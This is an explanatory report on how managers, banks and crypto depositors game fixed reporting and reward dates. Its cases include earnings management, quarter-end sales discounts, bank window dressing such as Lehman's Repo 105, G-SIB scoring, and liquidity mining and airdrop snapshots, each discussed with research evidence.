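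Executives cared most about matching profit in the same quarter of the previous year and meeting the analysts' average forecast. They explained that missing a forecast by a cent or two is damaging because investors assume any healthy company could have found the money somewhere, so one that falls just short must have run out of places to look. This belief sustains itself because, when most companies stretch to hit the target, even an honest small miss looks like a sign of trouble, and honest managers have to stretch as well.

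A later survey asked finance chiefs about other people's behaviour, which is easier to be frank about than one's own. According to Treasury & Risk's *Earnings Management Still Prevalent* (2012), researchers at Emory and Duke questioned 170 finance chiefs and concluded that up to 20% of companies manipulate earnings to misrepresent their performance. More than 99% of respondents thought that at least some companies manage their earnings.

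### Traces of real decisions in the accounts

In *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, Roychowdhury (2006) looked for such decisions in published accounts from 1987 to 2001. Suspect company-years were those with a profit between zero and 0.5% of total assets, just above the gap. For each industry and year, Roychowdhury estimated the normal cash flow, production cost and discretionary spending (research, advertising and administration) for a company with a given level and growth of sales. Compared with this norm, discounts and easy credit should bring in less cash per dollar of sales, overproduction should raise production costs, and cuts should lower discretionary spending.

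All three differences appeared. Compared with other companies, the suspects had cash flow that was lower by about 2% of assets, production costs that were higher by about 5%, and discretionary spending that was lower by about 6%.

A company that barely breaks even may be having a bad year, when a sensible manager would cut prices and advertising anyway. Roychowdhury ran several checks to separate loss avoidance from a reasonable response to economic circumstances, and judged that the results together seemed "more consistent" with loss avoidance. The caution is justified because, without a record of what managers intended, the norm for each company is an estimate, and an error in that estimate looks exactly like manipulation.

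### Floors, caps and quotas

When a reward jumps or starts growing at a different rate at some level of results, people have a reason to move results towards that level or away from it. Suppose a chief executive gets 5% of all profit between $10 million and $20 million. If profit is heading for $18 million, an extra million is worth $50,000 to the executive. If it's heading for $6 million, there will be no bonus whatever happens, so the executive does better to record some of next year's costs now. At $25 million, further profit earns the executive nothing, so the executive would rather save the surplus for a leaner year.

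*The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions* (Healy, 1985) studied 94 large US companies whose bonuses began at a profit floor and sometimes stopped growing at a cap. Under plans with both, accruals lowered reported profit in 91% of company-years below the floor and 90% of those above the cap, but in only 54% of those in between, where extra profit raised the bonus.

The result for the cap has held up better than the result for the floor. Low accruals push profit down, so a company can land below the floor because of its accruals, and sorting companies by profit then creates the pattern Healy was looking for. *Annual Bonus Schemes and the Manipulation of Earnings* (Holthausen, Larcker and Sloan, 1995) used confidential data on actual bonuses and also found managers lowering profit at the cap, but found no sign of it below the floor. An auditor who looks only for inflated figures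 would miss managers holding results down at the cap before the scoring date.

Sales staff often influence when a customer signs, though they can't change an accrual. Companies end their financial years in different months, which allowed Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, to separate the effect of the year end from seasonal changes in an industry's sales. Oyer found that manufacturers sold more in the last quarter of their own financial year and less in the first quarter of the next. Annual quotas would explain both, since a salesperson who is short of the quota rushes to close deals before the year ends and has few left when the new one starts.

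Harder work before the deadline would also explain the rise in sales, and companies should welcome that. The fall afterwards is more suspicious, because it suggests that at least some of the sales would have happened anyway. But staff may also rest after a hard quarter, and total sales figures can't show whether the fall came from rest or from deals being closed early. Telling the two apart requires data on individual deals and their prices.

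*The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) uses the internal sales records of a large vendor of business software. The vendor paid commission at a rate that rose with a salesperson's total sales for the quarter, from about 2% up to 25%, and returned to the lowest rate at the start of each quarter.

Suppose such a scheme pays 2% on the first $1 million of a salesperson's sales in a quarter and 20% on everything above it. By 20 March a salesperson has sold $1 million, and another customer is ready to pay $500,000 in April. That sale would be the first of the new quarter and would earn a commission of $10,000. If the customer instead signs in March at a 30% discount, the price is $350,000 and the commission is $70,000. The salesperson gains $60,000 from a discount that costs the company $150,000 in revenue. With a flat rate of 5%, the same discount would cut the commission from $25,000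 to $17,500, so the salesperson would wait.

The scheme can also reward delay. A salesperson who has sold little this quarter and expects a large deal in the next one earns more by holding a small deal until then, when it will bring a higher commission rate. This gave Larkin a much better test than counting quarter-end sales, because on the same date some salespeople had a reason to close deals quickly and others to delay them. Salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when closing a deal paid them more. Larkin estimated the cost to the vendor at 6% to 8% of revenue.

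Larkin's checks did not support the explanation that the vendor deliberately offered low prices to customers who would not otherwise buy. The study is some of the best evidence on gaming a known date because it covers individual decisions and measures their cost. But it covers only one company, with a steep commission scheme and a product that costs almost nothing to copy, which leaves a lot of room for discounts. A steel mill couldn't sell at 30% off for long. The vendor may also have benefited from the scheme, since steep commissions attract and keep very good salespeople. Larkin measured the cost of the mispricing but did not show that a flat commission would have earned the company more.

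### Stricter rules for the accounts

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, made chief executives and chief financial officers personally certify their companies' accounts and required companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting. Cohen, Dey and Lys tracked accrual-based and real earnings management from 1987 to 2005 in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008). Accrual-based management rose until 2002 and then fell, while real management did the opposite. Companies that only just reached a target after the Act used accruals less and real methods more than similar companies had before it.

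We would expect this if managers weigh the drawbacks of the two methods. A finance chief who might go to prison over an estimate can still approve a discount. But the Act reached almost all listed companies at about the same time, so Cohen and colleagues had no unaffected group for comparison. The stock market had also just collapsed, and Enron had made investors and auditors more suspicious regardless of the new law. The study provides good evidence that the mix changed in those years, but weaker evidence that the Act was the cause.

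A switch from accounting tricks to real methods is also a little hard to reconcile with the disappearance of the gap at zero. Either way of turning a small loss into a profit would produce the gap, so if managers had replaced each accounting trick with a real one, small losses should have stayed rare after 2002. Perhaps real methods replaced only some of the tricks. Or perhaps managers cared less about zero and worked towards the analysts' forecast instead, which would fit what finance chiefs told Graham and colleagues. In either case, the stricter rules probably gave investors more reliable accounts, though they may also have led some companies to cancel research.

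The US clawback rule has a similar limit. Under Rule 10D-1, which the SEC adopted in 2022 to carry out a section of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, listed companies must have a policy for recovering executive pay. If a company has to correct a material error in its accounts, it must take back the extra pay its executives received in the previous three financial years because of the wrong figures. For example, if an executive's bonus is 1% of profit and the company corrects its reported profit from $50 million to $45 million, the executive owes $50,000, even if someone else made the mistake.

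The clawback rule removes some of the gain from a false or careless figure. But it doesn't apply to the machine maker that sold for $85,000 in March or the company that cancelled its research, because neither has anything to correct. Chan and colleagues (2015) studied companies that had adopted clawbacks voluntarily, before the rule, and found less accruals management afterwards but more real management. These companies may differ from the rest, so mandatory clawbacks could work differently.

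The clawback rule, Rule 10D-1, remains in force. An SEC roundtable in June 2025 named clawback requirements as an area for possible reconsideration, according to Mayer Brown's *SEC Sends Three Rulemaking Proposals for OIRA Review* (2026). The SEC's subsequent proposal of 13 November 2026, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), covers what companies must disclose and does not list Rule 10D-1 for amendment. The existing disclosure requirements also stay in effect for now, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026). If the SEC adopted the changes in 2027, companies with calendar financial years would first have to use them in 2029.

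### Reporting twice a year instead of four times

Another possible remedy is fewer scoring dates. Suppose a company can start a project in January that costs $3 million immediately and brings in $600,000 a month from February. By the end of March the project has lowered profit by $1.8 million, and by the end of June it has broken even. A manager who reports every six months instead of every quarter therefore doesn't have to explain a drop in first-quarter profit.

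The US SEC began to require annual reports in 1935, moved to half-yearly reports in 1955 and returned to quarterly ones in 1970, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2018) compares companies that began to report more often between 1950 and 1970 with companies whose reporting frequency stayed the same, a comparison group that the work on Sarbanes-Oxley lacked. After a company began to report more often, its yearly investment in fixed assets fell by about 1.5% to 1.9% of total assets relative to the others.

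Kraft and colleagues conclude that short-sightedness is the more likely cause of the lower investment, because they found that the companies' efficiency and sales growth declined. Lower investment can be good if frequent reports help shareholders stop managers from building factories to enlarge their own empires, but in that case the companies should have become more efficient.

British evidence differs from the American result. The UK required quarterly statements from 2007 to 2014. *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting* (Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, 2017) found no significant effect on companies' investment when the requirement began, and fewer than 10% of companies stopped quarterly reporting in the first year or so after it ended. This was a milder change than the American one. British companies could meet the requirement with a short description of the quarter and no profit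 figure, so managers had no profit target to miss in these reports. Ernstberger and colleagues (2017) studied quarterly reporting across the European Union and found that it was associated with more real earnings management, which fits the American result better than the British one. The American and British findings could both be right if the harm comes from reporting a specific number on a known date, but this is only a guess, because the studies also differ in country, law and period.

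The SEC may soon provide another test. On 5 May 2026 it proposed letting companies replace quarterly reports with half-yearly ones, a change President Trump had called for the year before. According to Fenwick's *SEC Proposal Would Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting on New Form 10-S* (2026), each company would choose once a year and could not switch partway through. It could still announce results for the first and third quarters.

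The proposal has met heavy opposition. Keep It Quarterly's *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), a page from a campaign against the change, counts more than 200,000 comments and cites an Ohio State tracker showing that 99% of them opposed it. The Council of Institutional Investors' *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026) also opposes it, on behalf of pension funds and other investors with about $5.2 trillion. A group of Wharton professors argue in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC overstates the benefits and understates the harms.

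Quarterly reports are still compulsory as of early December 2026. The SEC's commissioners would have to vote a second time before the proposed rule on semiannual reporting could take effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Semiannual Reporting Proposal Clears White House Review* (2026). The SEC's *Comments on Proposed Rule on Semiannual Reporting* (2026) lists staff meetings with outside parties as late as 24 November.

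Even if the SEC adopts the rule, many companies may keep reporting quarterly. EU law requires only half-yearly reports, yet about half of European public companies still report every quarter to satisfy investors, according to Dorsey & Whitney. Switching would be voluntary, and the American companies that did so might well be the ones that already planned to invest more. If their investment then rose, it would be hard to tell whether dropping the quarterly deadlines had caused it.

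## Banks that report a snapshot and banks that report an average

Cutting the number of scoring dates leaves the remaining ones just as predictable. A regulator can also keep the dates but score the average over the whole period, not just the last day. Bank regulators do this in some countries but not others, which makes banks the closest thing to a natural experiment on scoring schedules.

### How a bank shrinks for a day

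A bank pays for its assets partly with borrowed money and partly with its owners' money, which is called capital. Losses come out of capital first, so a bank with more capital per dollar of assets can lose more before it fails. The leverage ratio is capital divided by total assets. It became a standard measure under Basel III, the international bank rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

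Banks do much of their short-term borrowing through repurchase agreements, or repos. The bank sells securities for cash and agrees to buy them back, often the next day, for slightly more. This is in effect a loan with the securities as collateral. Munyan (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets*, gives the example of a dealer that borrows $10 million overnight at 2% a year and repays $10,000,556. Until then, the lender holds about $10.1 million of US government notes in case the dealer fails.

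An overnight loan ends the next day, so a bank can shrink its balance sheet just by selling the securities the loan paid for and not borrowing again. Suppose a regulator requires a leverage ratio of at least 3% and checks it on 31 March.

| $ billion | 30 March | 31 March | 1 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans and other assets | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Government bonds | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Repo borrowing | 20 | 0 | 20 |
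| Other debt | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| Capital | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Leverage ratio | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |

The bank would pass only on 31 March, much as the workshop manager repaid the overdraft for only one morning. If the regulator averaged assets over the 90 days of the quarter, the ratio would barely rise above 2.5%.

The bank is not much safer even on 31 March. The leverage ratio counts a dollar of government bonds the same as a dollar of risky loans, so a bank that wants to shrink cheaply gets rid of its safest assets, which are the easiest to sell and buy back.

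### Repo 105

Lehman Brothers, the US investment bank that went bankrupt in September 2008, shrank its reported balance sheet without really selling anything.

In an ordinary repo, the borrower keeps the securities on its balance sheet and records the cash as a debt. In what Lehman's staff called Repo 105, the firm handed over at least $105 of securities for every $100 of cash, and used this unusually large excess to justify recording the transaction as a sale. Lehman removed the securities from its balance sheet and recorded no debt, although it still had to return the cash and take the securities back. It used the cash to pay off other debts, so both its assets and its debts looked smaller. Usually seven to ten days after the transaction, when the new quarter had begun, it borrowed money to buy the securities back and returned them to its balance sheet.

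From mid-2007, investors and rating agencies pressed investment banks to reduce their leverage. Lehman published its net leverage, the ratio of its assets (minus some items such as goodwill) to its tangible equity, and a lower ratio made the bank look safer.

| Quarter ending | Moved off the balance sheet | Reported net leverage | Net leverage without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
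| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Lehman's auditor usually treated a change of 0.1 in net leverage as large enough to matter. On these numbers, Repo 105 hid how high Lehman's leverage was much more than it hid the trend, since net leverage fell by about four points with or without it.

Lehman could have borrowed against the same securities more cheaply with ordinary repos, from largely the same lenders, so a need for cash doesn't explain its use of Repo 105. As the February quarter closed, one manager asked a colleague for another $2 billion through Repo 105 or outright sales, adding, "Cost is irrelevant, we need to do it." Lehman could not find a US law firm willing to confirm that the transactions were true sales, so it moved securities from its American companies to its London one, which had a legal opinion to that effect under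 English law.

Lehman had an internal rule, which it didn't follow, that quarter-end use of Repo 105 should not exceed 120% of the daily average. The examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy could find no business reason for the rule except to keep the quarter-end jump from attracting attention.

Lehman stated in its published accounts that it treated all its repos as borrowing, which was untrue. The examiner did not decide whether the accounting broke the relevant standard, but concluded that a court could find the accounts materially misleading. Unlike Lehman's misstatement, the figure reported by a bank that really sells its bonds on 31 March is accurate for that day.

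### Two reporting rules in one market

The foreign banks that Munyan studied seem to have sold assets without promising to buy the same ones back. Munyan used confidential daily records from July 2008 to July 2014 of the US tri-party repo market, where banks from many countries borrow and a custodian bank handles the collateral. At the time, American banks had to report their capital ratios both as a quarterly average and as of the quarter's last day, while European and Japanese banks had to report only the last day's ratios.

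| Home of the bank | Reported figures | Usual borrowing | Fall on the last day of the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | Last day | $856 billion | $151 billion (18%) |
| Japan | Last day | $43 billion | $9 billion (20%) |
| United States | Last day and average | $725 billion | $11 billion (2%), which could be chance |

European banks' borrowing fell at all 24 quarter-ends, while American banks' borrowing fell at 11 and rose at 13. European banks began cutting their borrowing at least a week before the quarter ended, and more than half of the drop reversed on the first day of the new quarter.

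Borrowing doesn't seem to have fallen because lenders had less to lend. Money market funds, which invest people's spare cash for short periods, face withdrawals at quarter-ends, but these came to less than a tenth of the drop in repo, and the funds still had nearly $20 billion they couldn't invest. Repo interest rates also fell, whereas a shortage of cash to lend should have pushed them up.

Differences between European and American banks are harder to rule out. Munyan's best evidence on this is that European banks with less capital cut their borrowing more. For each percentage point by which the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets was lower, the cut was about $755 million larger per dealer. American banks showed no such pattern. Munyan also re-examined an earlier study that found quarter-end cuts among highly leveraged bank companies in the US. The link with leverage came from companies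 with foreign parents, which file the same American reports as the other companies but belong to groups that report a snapshot at home. This comparison is useful, but it rests on only 188 of 18,306 observations.

Japanese banks fit this pattern less well. When Munyan compared dealers that borrowed from the same lender, the Japanese ones showed no significant fall. *Regulatory Incentives and Quarter-End Dynamics in the Repo Market* (2017), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog Liberty Street Economics, also reports little change among Japanese banks. They calculated the leverage ratio on the last day of the quarter, so some banks evidently don't take advantage of reporting a snapshot.

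American banks aren't a perfect comparison group either, because they trade with the Europeans. European banks' net lending to other dealers was about $33 billion a day, but less than $0.25 billion at quarter-ends, according to Liberty Street Economics. Every dollar lent in this market is borrowed by another dealer, so the American banks' positions had to shift too. If American banks step in where Europeans withdraw, the gap between the two groups overstates the effect of the reporting rule. This can't explain much of Munyan's result, because American borrowing in the tri-party market hardly moved.

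The timing of later changes also points to regulation. Banks began to publish the Basel III leverage ratio in early 2015. *The financial sector* (2018), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), reports that the year-end fall in large euro area banks' borrowing from US money market funds grew from about $35 billion to more than $145 billion. The pattern was similar at Swiss banks, which also reported a snapshot, and weaker at British and American banks, which reported averages. Taxes give banks another reason to shrink at year-end, so not all of the $145 billion is due to the ratio. *The Regulatory and Monetary Policy Nexus in the Repo Market* attributes an 80% increase in European dealers' window dressing to regional differences in how countries applied Basel III.

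The BIS warned that under snapshot reporting the leverage ratio "may end up being met only four times a year". When banks cut their repo borrowing around a reporting date, lenders have to find somewhere else to put their cash for a night or two. Since September 2013, much of it has gone to the Federal Reserve, which offers to borrow it through its own repos.

### When Britain changed its rule

Britain gives a cleaner test because the same banks switched from one method to the other. In 2016 the seven largest UK-regulated banks had to report a leverage ratio of at least 3%. They measured their balance-sheet assets on the last day of each month in the quarter and averaged the three figures. From January 2017 they had to measure them every day.

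Van Horen and Kotidis (2018), in *Repo Market Functioning*, studied repos in UK government bonds. The change affected four dealers in this market (Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds and Santander) but not the other 12. Under the month-end rule, the four cut their repo borrowing at each month-end. They stopped doing so after the switch, while the other dealers behaved as before. The chart showing this covers only five month-ends, from October 2016 to February 2017, with three under the old rule and two under the new one. However, no other change in regulation or monetary policy coincided with the switch.

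The month-end cuts also bear out Munyan's prediction about averaging a few known dates, which still lets banks game each one. Regulators outside the US planned to average three month-end figures, and Munyan warned that banks would window-dress three times a quarter instead of once.

Daily averaging had a drawback. Under the snapshot rule, the bank in the example could hold $120 billion of assets for most of the quarter. If the 3% minimum applies to the daily average, the bank has to keep its average assets to $100 billion or add $600 million of capital. Repo is an obvious thing to cut because it earns very little per dollar of assets.

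The four British dealers did cut back on repo, mainly for their smaller clients, such as minor funds with cash to lend overnight. Van Horen and Kotidis calculated that these clients would have been able to place 32% less cash, or about £2.9 billion, if no other dealers had stepped in. But foreign dealers did, and the unaffected dealers' share of business with small clients rose from 39% to 49%. The cut may also have been temporary. Later studies cited in *Leverage ratio and risk-taking* found that the leverage ratio affected the price of repo but not the amount, perhaps because banks were still adjusting at the time of the early studies.

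The new rule applied daily averaging to only part of the ratio. Banks still measured their capital and off-balance-sheet commitments at month-ends. Daily averaging therefore removed the month-end dip in the item it covered, but banks still knew the dates on which the rest would be measured.

### A score taken once a year

Regulators require extra capital from global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure could damage the world's financial system. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision gives each large bank a score based on measures such as its size and its links to other financial firms. The data come from the end of the bank's financial year.

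The extra requirement rises in steps. On BIS's published scale, a score of 130 to 229 means extra capital of 1% of risk-weighted assets (assets counted more heavily the riskier they are), and a score of 230 to 329 means 1.5%. Suppose a bank has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets and is on course to score 231 in December. If it reduces its derivatives enough to score 229, it needs $5 billion less capital.

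Banks in the European Union seem to respond to these steps. *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?* estimated their scores every quarter and found a large drop at the end of each year. Several banks' scores repeatedly fell far enough to reduce their capital requirements, and a few banks appear to have stayed off the G-SIB list in some years. Banks with more capital to spare did less window dressing.

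A drop in December doesn't prove that the score caused it. ICMA, a bond-market trade association, points out in *The European repo market at 2024 year-end* (2025) that the leverage ratio, stress tests and some countries' bank levies all give banks reasons to shrink on the same date, and that their effects are difficult to separate. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, compared how different banks' positions changed over time and concluded that the scoring system was a cause. According to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank 'window dressing'*, the Committee's research attributed around half of the year-end contractions to the scoring system. Averaging only the score would therefore leave banks with other reasons to shrink in December.

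In March 2024 the Committee proposed calculating the scores from averages over the year. Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets* reports that the Committee asked whether banks should average daily, month-end or quarter-end values, and that it preferred daily ones. That preference makes sense given what the British banks did at month-ends.

Three financial trade associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, replied that the proposal was not "founded on robust evidence" of window dressing. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, examined US data from 2018 to 2023 and found no clear evidence of systematic window dressing, contrary to earlier research at the Federal Reserve Board. These groups have an obvious interest in the answer, and the Forum's US results are weak evidence against the findings on European banks.

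Their members would also face costs. Banks would have to calculate far more figures to report daily averages. Averaging could also calm the repo market at year-end but reduce the amount of business that banks can take on, according to *Basel war on window-dressing may smooth liquidity, at a price*. The reform is partly meant to cause that reduction, though, since a bank that meets its capital requirements only because regulators measure it in December has too little capital for its size during the rest of the year.

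The scores in the Basel Committee's November 2025 assessment did not yet use averages and still relied on data from the end of the 2024 financial year. In January 2026 the Committee issued its *Instructions for the end-2025 G-SIB assessment exercise* (2026).

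## Crypto depositors when liquidity mining rewards end

Crypto projects usually want to look bigger, unlike a bank that shrinks itself to look safe on a reporting date. Many projects pay people for a limited time to deposit money. When the payments stop, depositors withdraw much of the money.

### How a pool pays its depositors

A liquidity pool is a shared stock of crypto tokens, run by a program on a blockchain (a public ledger). On an exchange such as Uniswap, each pool holds two kinds of token. A trader swaps one kind for the other and pays a small fee to the depositors. On a lending service such as Compound or Aave, borrowers take tokens from the pool and pay interest.

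The price in an exchange pool depends on the ratio of the two tokens, so a large trade moves the price against the trader. The effect is smaller in a bigger pool, so traders prefer those. A new pool therefore struggles to attract traders until it has deposits, but depositors are hard to attract until there are traders. Projects try to solve this with liquidity mining, in which they issue new tokens of their own and give them to depositors, and sometimes to borrowers, for as long as the money stays in. The tokens usually carry votes on how the project is run, but recipients can also sell them.

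The usual measure of a project's success is total value locked, the dollar value of everything in its pools. Park and Stinner (2024), in *Phantom Liquidity in Decentralized Lending*, note that lending platforms often advertise it. According to Greenfield Capital, a project that opens with $1 million of deposits often struggles to get the attention that one with $50 million gets. Total value locked describes a single moment, and it rises with token prices even if nobody deposits anything.

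### What a depositor has to weigh

Uniswap's 2020 programme paid each of four pools about 83,333 of its UNI tokens a day, worth roughly $290,000 at $3.50 each. Someone with $10,000 in a pool of $500 million would have received about $5.80 a day. If trading fees had brought in another $2 a day, the total would have been about $7.80.

Depositors also face a price risk called impermanent loss, which can offset this income. Suppose the $10,000 is half in ether, the main currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and half in a stablecoin, a token designed to stay at $1. If the price of ether doubles, traders buy ether from the pool until the pool's price catches up. The depositor ends up with less ether and more stablecoins, worth $14,142 in total, while the original tokens would have been worth $15,000. Fees of $2 a day would take more than a year to make up the $858 difference, but fees and rewards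 together would take less than four months. *Risks and Returns of Uniswap V3 Liquidity Providers* (2022), which studies a later version of the exchange, found that depositors' results varied widely and that the simple, safe strategies earned only modest returns.

When the rewards end, income falls to $2 a day. If a rival exchange pays $7 a day for the same pair of tokens, the price risk is much the same, so the depositor only has to compare the extra $5 a day with the cost of moving. Blockchain transaction fees don't depend much on the amount moved. If they come to $50, the depositor recovers them in ten days. Someone with $200 in the pool would gain 10 cents a day and need 500 days to recover the same fees, so we expect large depositors to leave and many small ones to stay.

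### SushiSwap and Uniswap in 2020

SushiSwap opened in late August 2020 as a near copy of Uniswap, with a reward token called SUSHI. At first, people earned SUSHI by depositing money in Uniswap and giving SushiSwap the tokens that represented those deposits. On 9 September, SushiSwap used these tokens to withdraw the money and move it to its own pools.

The Block's *A proposal* (2020) reports that Uniswap's deposits rose from $300 million to $1.96 billion before the move to SushiSwap and dropped to $518 million after it. The rise lasted two weeks and happened largely because people were preparing to take their money elsewhere. Russo (2020), in *SushiSwap Drains Uniswap Liquidity. Still, Everyone Won*, used another tracker and put the total after the move at $430 million, which was still 50% more than before SushiSwap existed.

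Academic studies suggest that the attack did Uniswap little harm. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Stronger?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) found no significant fall in Uniswap's deposits from the attack, and an improvement in its trading. In *Token Incentives and Platform Competition*, Liu, Chen and Zhu estimated that Uniswap pools whose token pairs earned SUSHI rewards on SushiSwap had about 36% more liquidity than comparable pools whose pairs did not. One likely reason is that the publicity brought new people to both exchanges.

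Uniswap responded with its own rewards. Uniswap Labs' *Introducing UNI* (2020) announced on 16 September that the programme would run from 18 September to 17 November and pay 5 million UNI to each of the four pools, so the end date was public before the programme began.

Deposits grew to more than $3 billion. Outumuro reported at the time, in *Uniswap LPs Prove to be Fickle as UNI Holders Stick Around*, that they had fallen by over half, to $1.32 billion, within days of the rewards ending. That was still 76% more than on 16 September, before the announcement.

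The fall is easier to attribute to the rewards than the 76% is. SushiSwap had already attracted many depositors to Uniswap by 16 September, and dollar totals also change with token prices. Liu and colleagues avoided the price problem by counting shares in each pool instead of dollars, and compared rewarded pools with similar unrewarded ones. They too found a sharp drop when the UNI rewards ended, though the pools that lost the rewards stayed above the comparison pools for the last two weeks of November. They attribute this to SushiSwap's continuing rewards rather than a lasting effect of Uniswap's. Their matched sample included only three of the four UNI pools.

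Much of the money went to rivals. SushiSwap's deposits were up 257% on the month before. Traders mostly stayed, and Uniswap kept nearly 60% of trading on exchanges of this type, which may also explain why the pools didn't empty. By The Block's figures, daily trading was slightly higher in the two weeks after the programme than in the two weeks before, while deposits had more than halved, so each remaining dollar earned more than twice as much in fees. The number of depositors had doubled since the rewards began, but the average deposit was smaller, as we would expect given the fixed cost of moving, though some of the small depositors may have forgotten about their money.

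Other depositors left much sooner. Nansen's *All Hail MasterChef* looked at about 28 copies of SushiSwap's reward contract, which users call farms. Of those who joined on a farm's launch day, 42% left within 24 hours and about 70% had left by the third day, even though the farms were still paying rewards. Rewards per dollar are usually highest at launch and shrink as more people join, so the first day attracts people who watch rates most closely. Of all the farmers Nansen counted, half left within 15 days and 13% still had money deposited. The study counts blockchain addresses, about 34,000 in total, and one person can have many, so its percentages don't measure how many people or how much money left.

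### Deposits borrowed straight back

Compound and Aave paid rewards to borrowers as well as depositors, and some users collected both with the same money. Suppose a lending pool lets people borrow up to 80% of what they deposit. A user deposits $100 of a stablecoin, borrows $80 of it, deposits that, borrows $64, and so on. The user's deposits approach $500 and their loans approach $400, but only $100 is left for other people to borrow.

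Without rewards, this strategy would lose money. At Compound's average rates of 1.8% for depositors and 5.8% for borrowers, the user would earn $9 a year and pay $23.20. If the project adds a 4% reward on both sides, the user receives another $36 and gains $21.80 overall on the original $100. An ordinary $100 deposit would earn $5.80 with the same reward.

Park and Stinner call deposits of this kind "phantom liquidity". They examined every deposit and loan on the Ethereum versions of Compound and Aave from 2019 to early 2023. They put the accounts that made phantom deposits in the same group as automated services that move clients' money to wherever rewards are highest. One such service had $54 million of clients' money on Compound in February 2023 and had used it to build up $111 million of loans. In stablecoin pools that paid rewards, phantom deposits averaged 22% of the total on Compound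 and 29% on Aave. When there were no rewards, the whole group's deposits made up only 3% of the total on Compound and 1% on Aave.

When Aave began paying rewards in April 2021, the group's deposits there rose from $39 million to $1.22 billion in ten days. Aave cut the rewards three times before ending them in May 2022, and by then the group had already withdrawn almost 85% of its deposits. Comparing deposits just before and after the final day would have missed most of the withdrawals.

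On both services, deposits and loans rose when rewards started or increased and fell by less when rewards were cut or ended. Park and Stinner compared each affected pool with pools whose rewards hadn't changed. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect somewhat, because money that leaves Aave may move to Compound. Comparing European and American banks in the repo market raised the same problem.

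Other users seem to have come out slightly ahead because of the looping. A user who loops money always deposits more than they borrow, and on average this left more to lend and lowered interest rates. Other borrowers paid $649 million less in interest, while other depositors earned $602 million less, for a net gain of $47 million. This estimate assumes that nobody else would have behaved differently without the looping, and the gain is small compared with the $638 million that the two projects paid in rewards.

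Borrowing in a loop can be a bet on price as well as a way to collect rewards. Someone who deposits ether, borrows stablecoins and buys more ether is betting that ether will rise. *DeFi Lending* (2026), a Bank of Canada study of a newer version of Aave, found that many users increase their borrowing through loops. High deposits from looping therefore don't prove that there is phantom liquidity, and one has to check whether users are borrowing back the same asset they deposited.

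### Deposits that appear for a snapshot

An airdrop is a free distribution of tokens, often to people who have used a project. The project may decide who qualifies by taking a snapshot, which is a record of accounts at one moment. Deposits that appear for a snapshot are a different problem from deposits that leave when rewards end, although people often discuss the two together.

Suppose a project promises $1 of tokens for every $100 on deposit at midnight on 30 June. Someone who deposits $1 million that evening and withdraws it in the morning gets $10,000. If the project instead averages deposits over the 100 days up to that date, one day's deposit earns only $100. Averaging removes most of the reward for a brief change in balances, as it did for British banks. But someone who deposits $1 million for all 100 days still gets the full $10,000 and has no reason to keep the money there afterward.

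Uniswap's liquidity mining already paid by the block, roughly every 14 seconds, so a deposit held for one day earned one day's reward. More than half of the money still left in November. Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, later based rewards on users' time-weighted average borrowing over ten two-week periods, according to Dune. A one-day loan earns very little under that rule, but a user who repays everything at the end of the tenth period loses no rewards.

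A project can also take the snapshot before telling anyone. Uniswap Labs announced its airdrop on 16 September 2020 but based it on records up to 1 September, so nobody could qualify by depositing money after hearing the news. It counted depositors' shares for every second since the exchange began. But once a few projects have done this, people start using other projects in the hope of a similar airdrop.

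In *Quest Love*, Al-Chami and Clark (2025) studied a blockchain company that gave users points for small tasks, such as transferring a token. Many users presumably expected the points to count towards an airdrop. When the company announced an airdrop and revealed that it had already taken the snapshot, completed tasks fell by 29.5% immediately, by 61.7% within two weeks and by 93.5% within eleven weeks. They rose again when some tasks began to pay in tokens, but hardly any users stayed throughout.

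The first drop came just when further work stopped counting, which is good evidence that people were working for the snapshot. However, the data cover tasks at one company, not deposits, and many of the accounts may have been automated. Holding about $10 of tokens in each account is easy for someone with one account but expensive for someone with a thousand, and when the company began to require this for one of the tasks, completions fell from 268,104 to 23,923.

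### Selling the tokens is not the same as leaving

Much of the recent evidence on airdrops is about how many recipients sold their tokens. BeInCrypto's *Delphi Says Airdrops Are Over as 94% of Wallets Dump* reports on a study of 3.7 million accounts that received one of six tokens. Depending on the token, 78% to 94% of the accounts sold most of their allocation within 90 days. Hecquet (2026), in *86% of HYPE Airdrop Wallets Sold Everything. Was it a success?*, examined all 94,019 accounts that received the token of Hyperliquid, a trading platform.

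Yet DL News lists Hyperliquid among the projects that stayed busy after launching a token. It also lists Optimism, another network built on Ethereum, where recipients sold 48% of the airdropped tokens in their first transfer, as Messias, Yaish and Livshits (2023), in *Airdrops*, calculated. A person can sell a free token and keep using the service, much as an employee can sell company shares and keep the job. (Optimism also offered further rewards after its launch, so some of its users may have stayed for those.)

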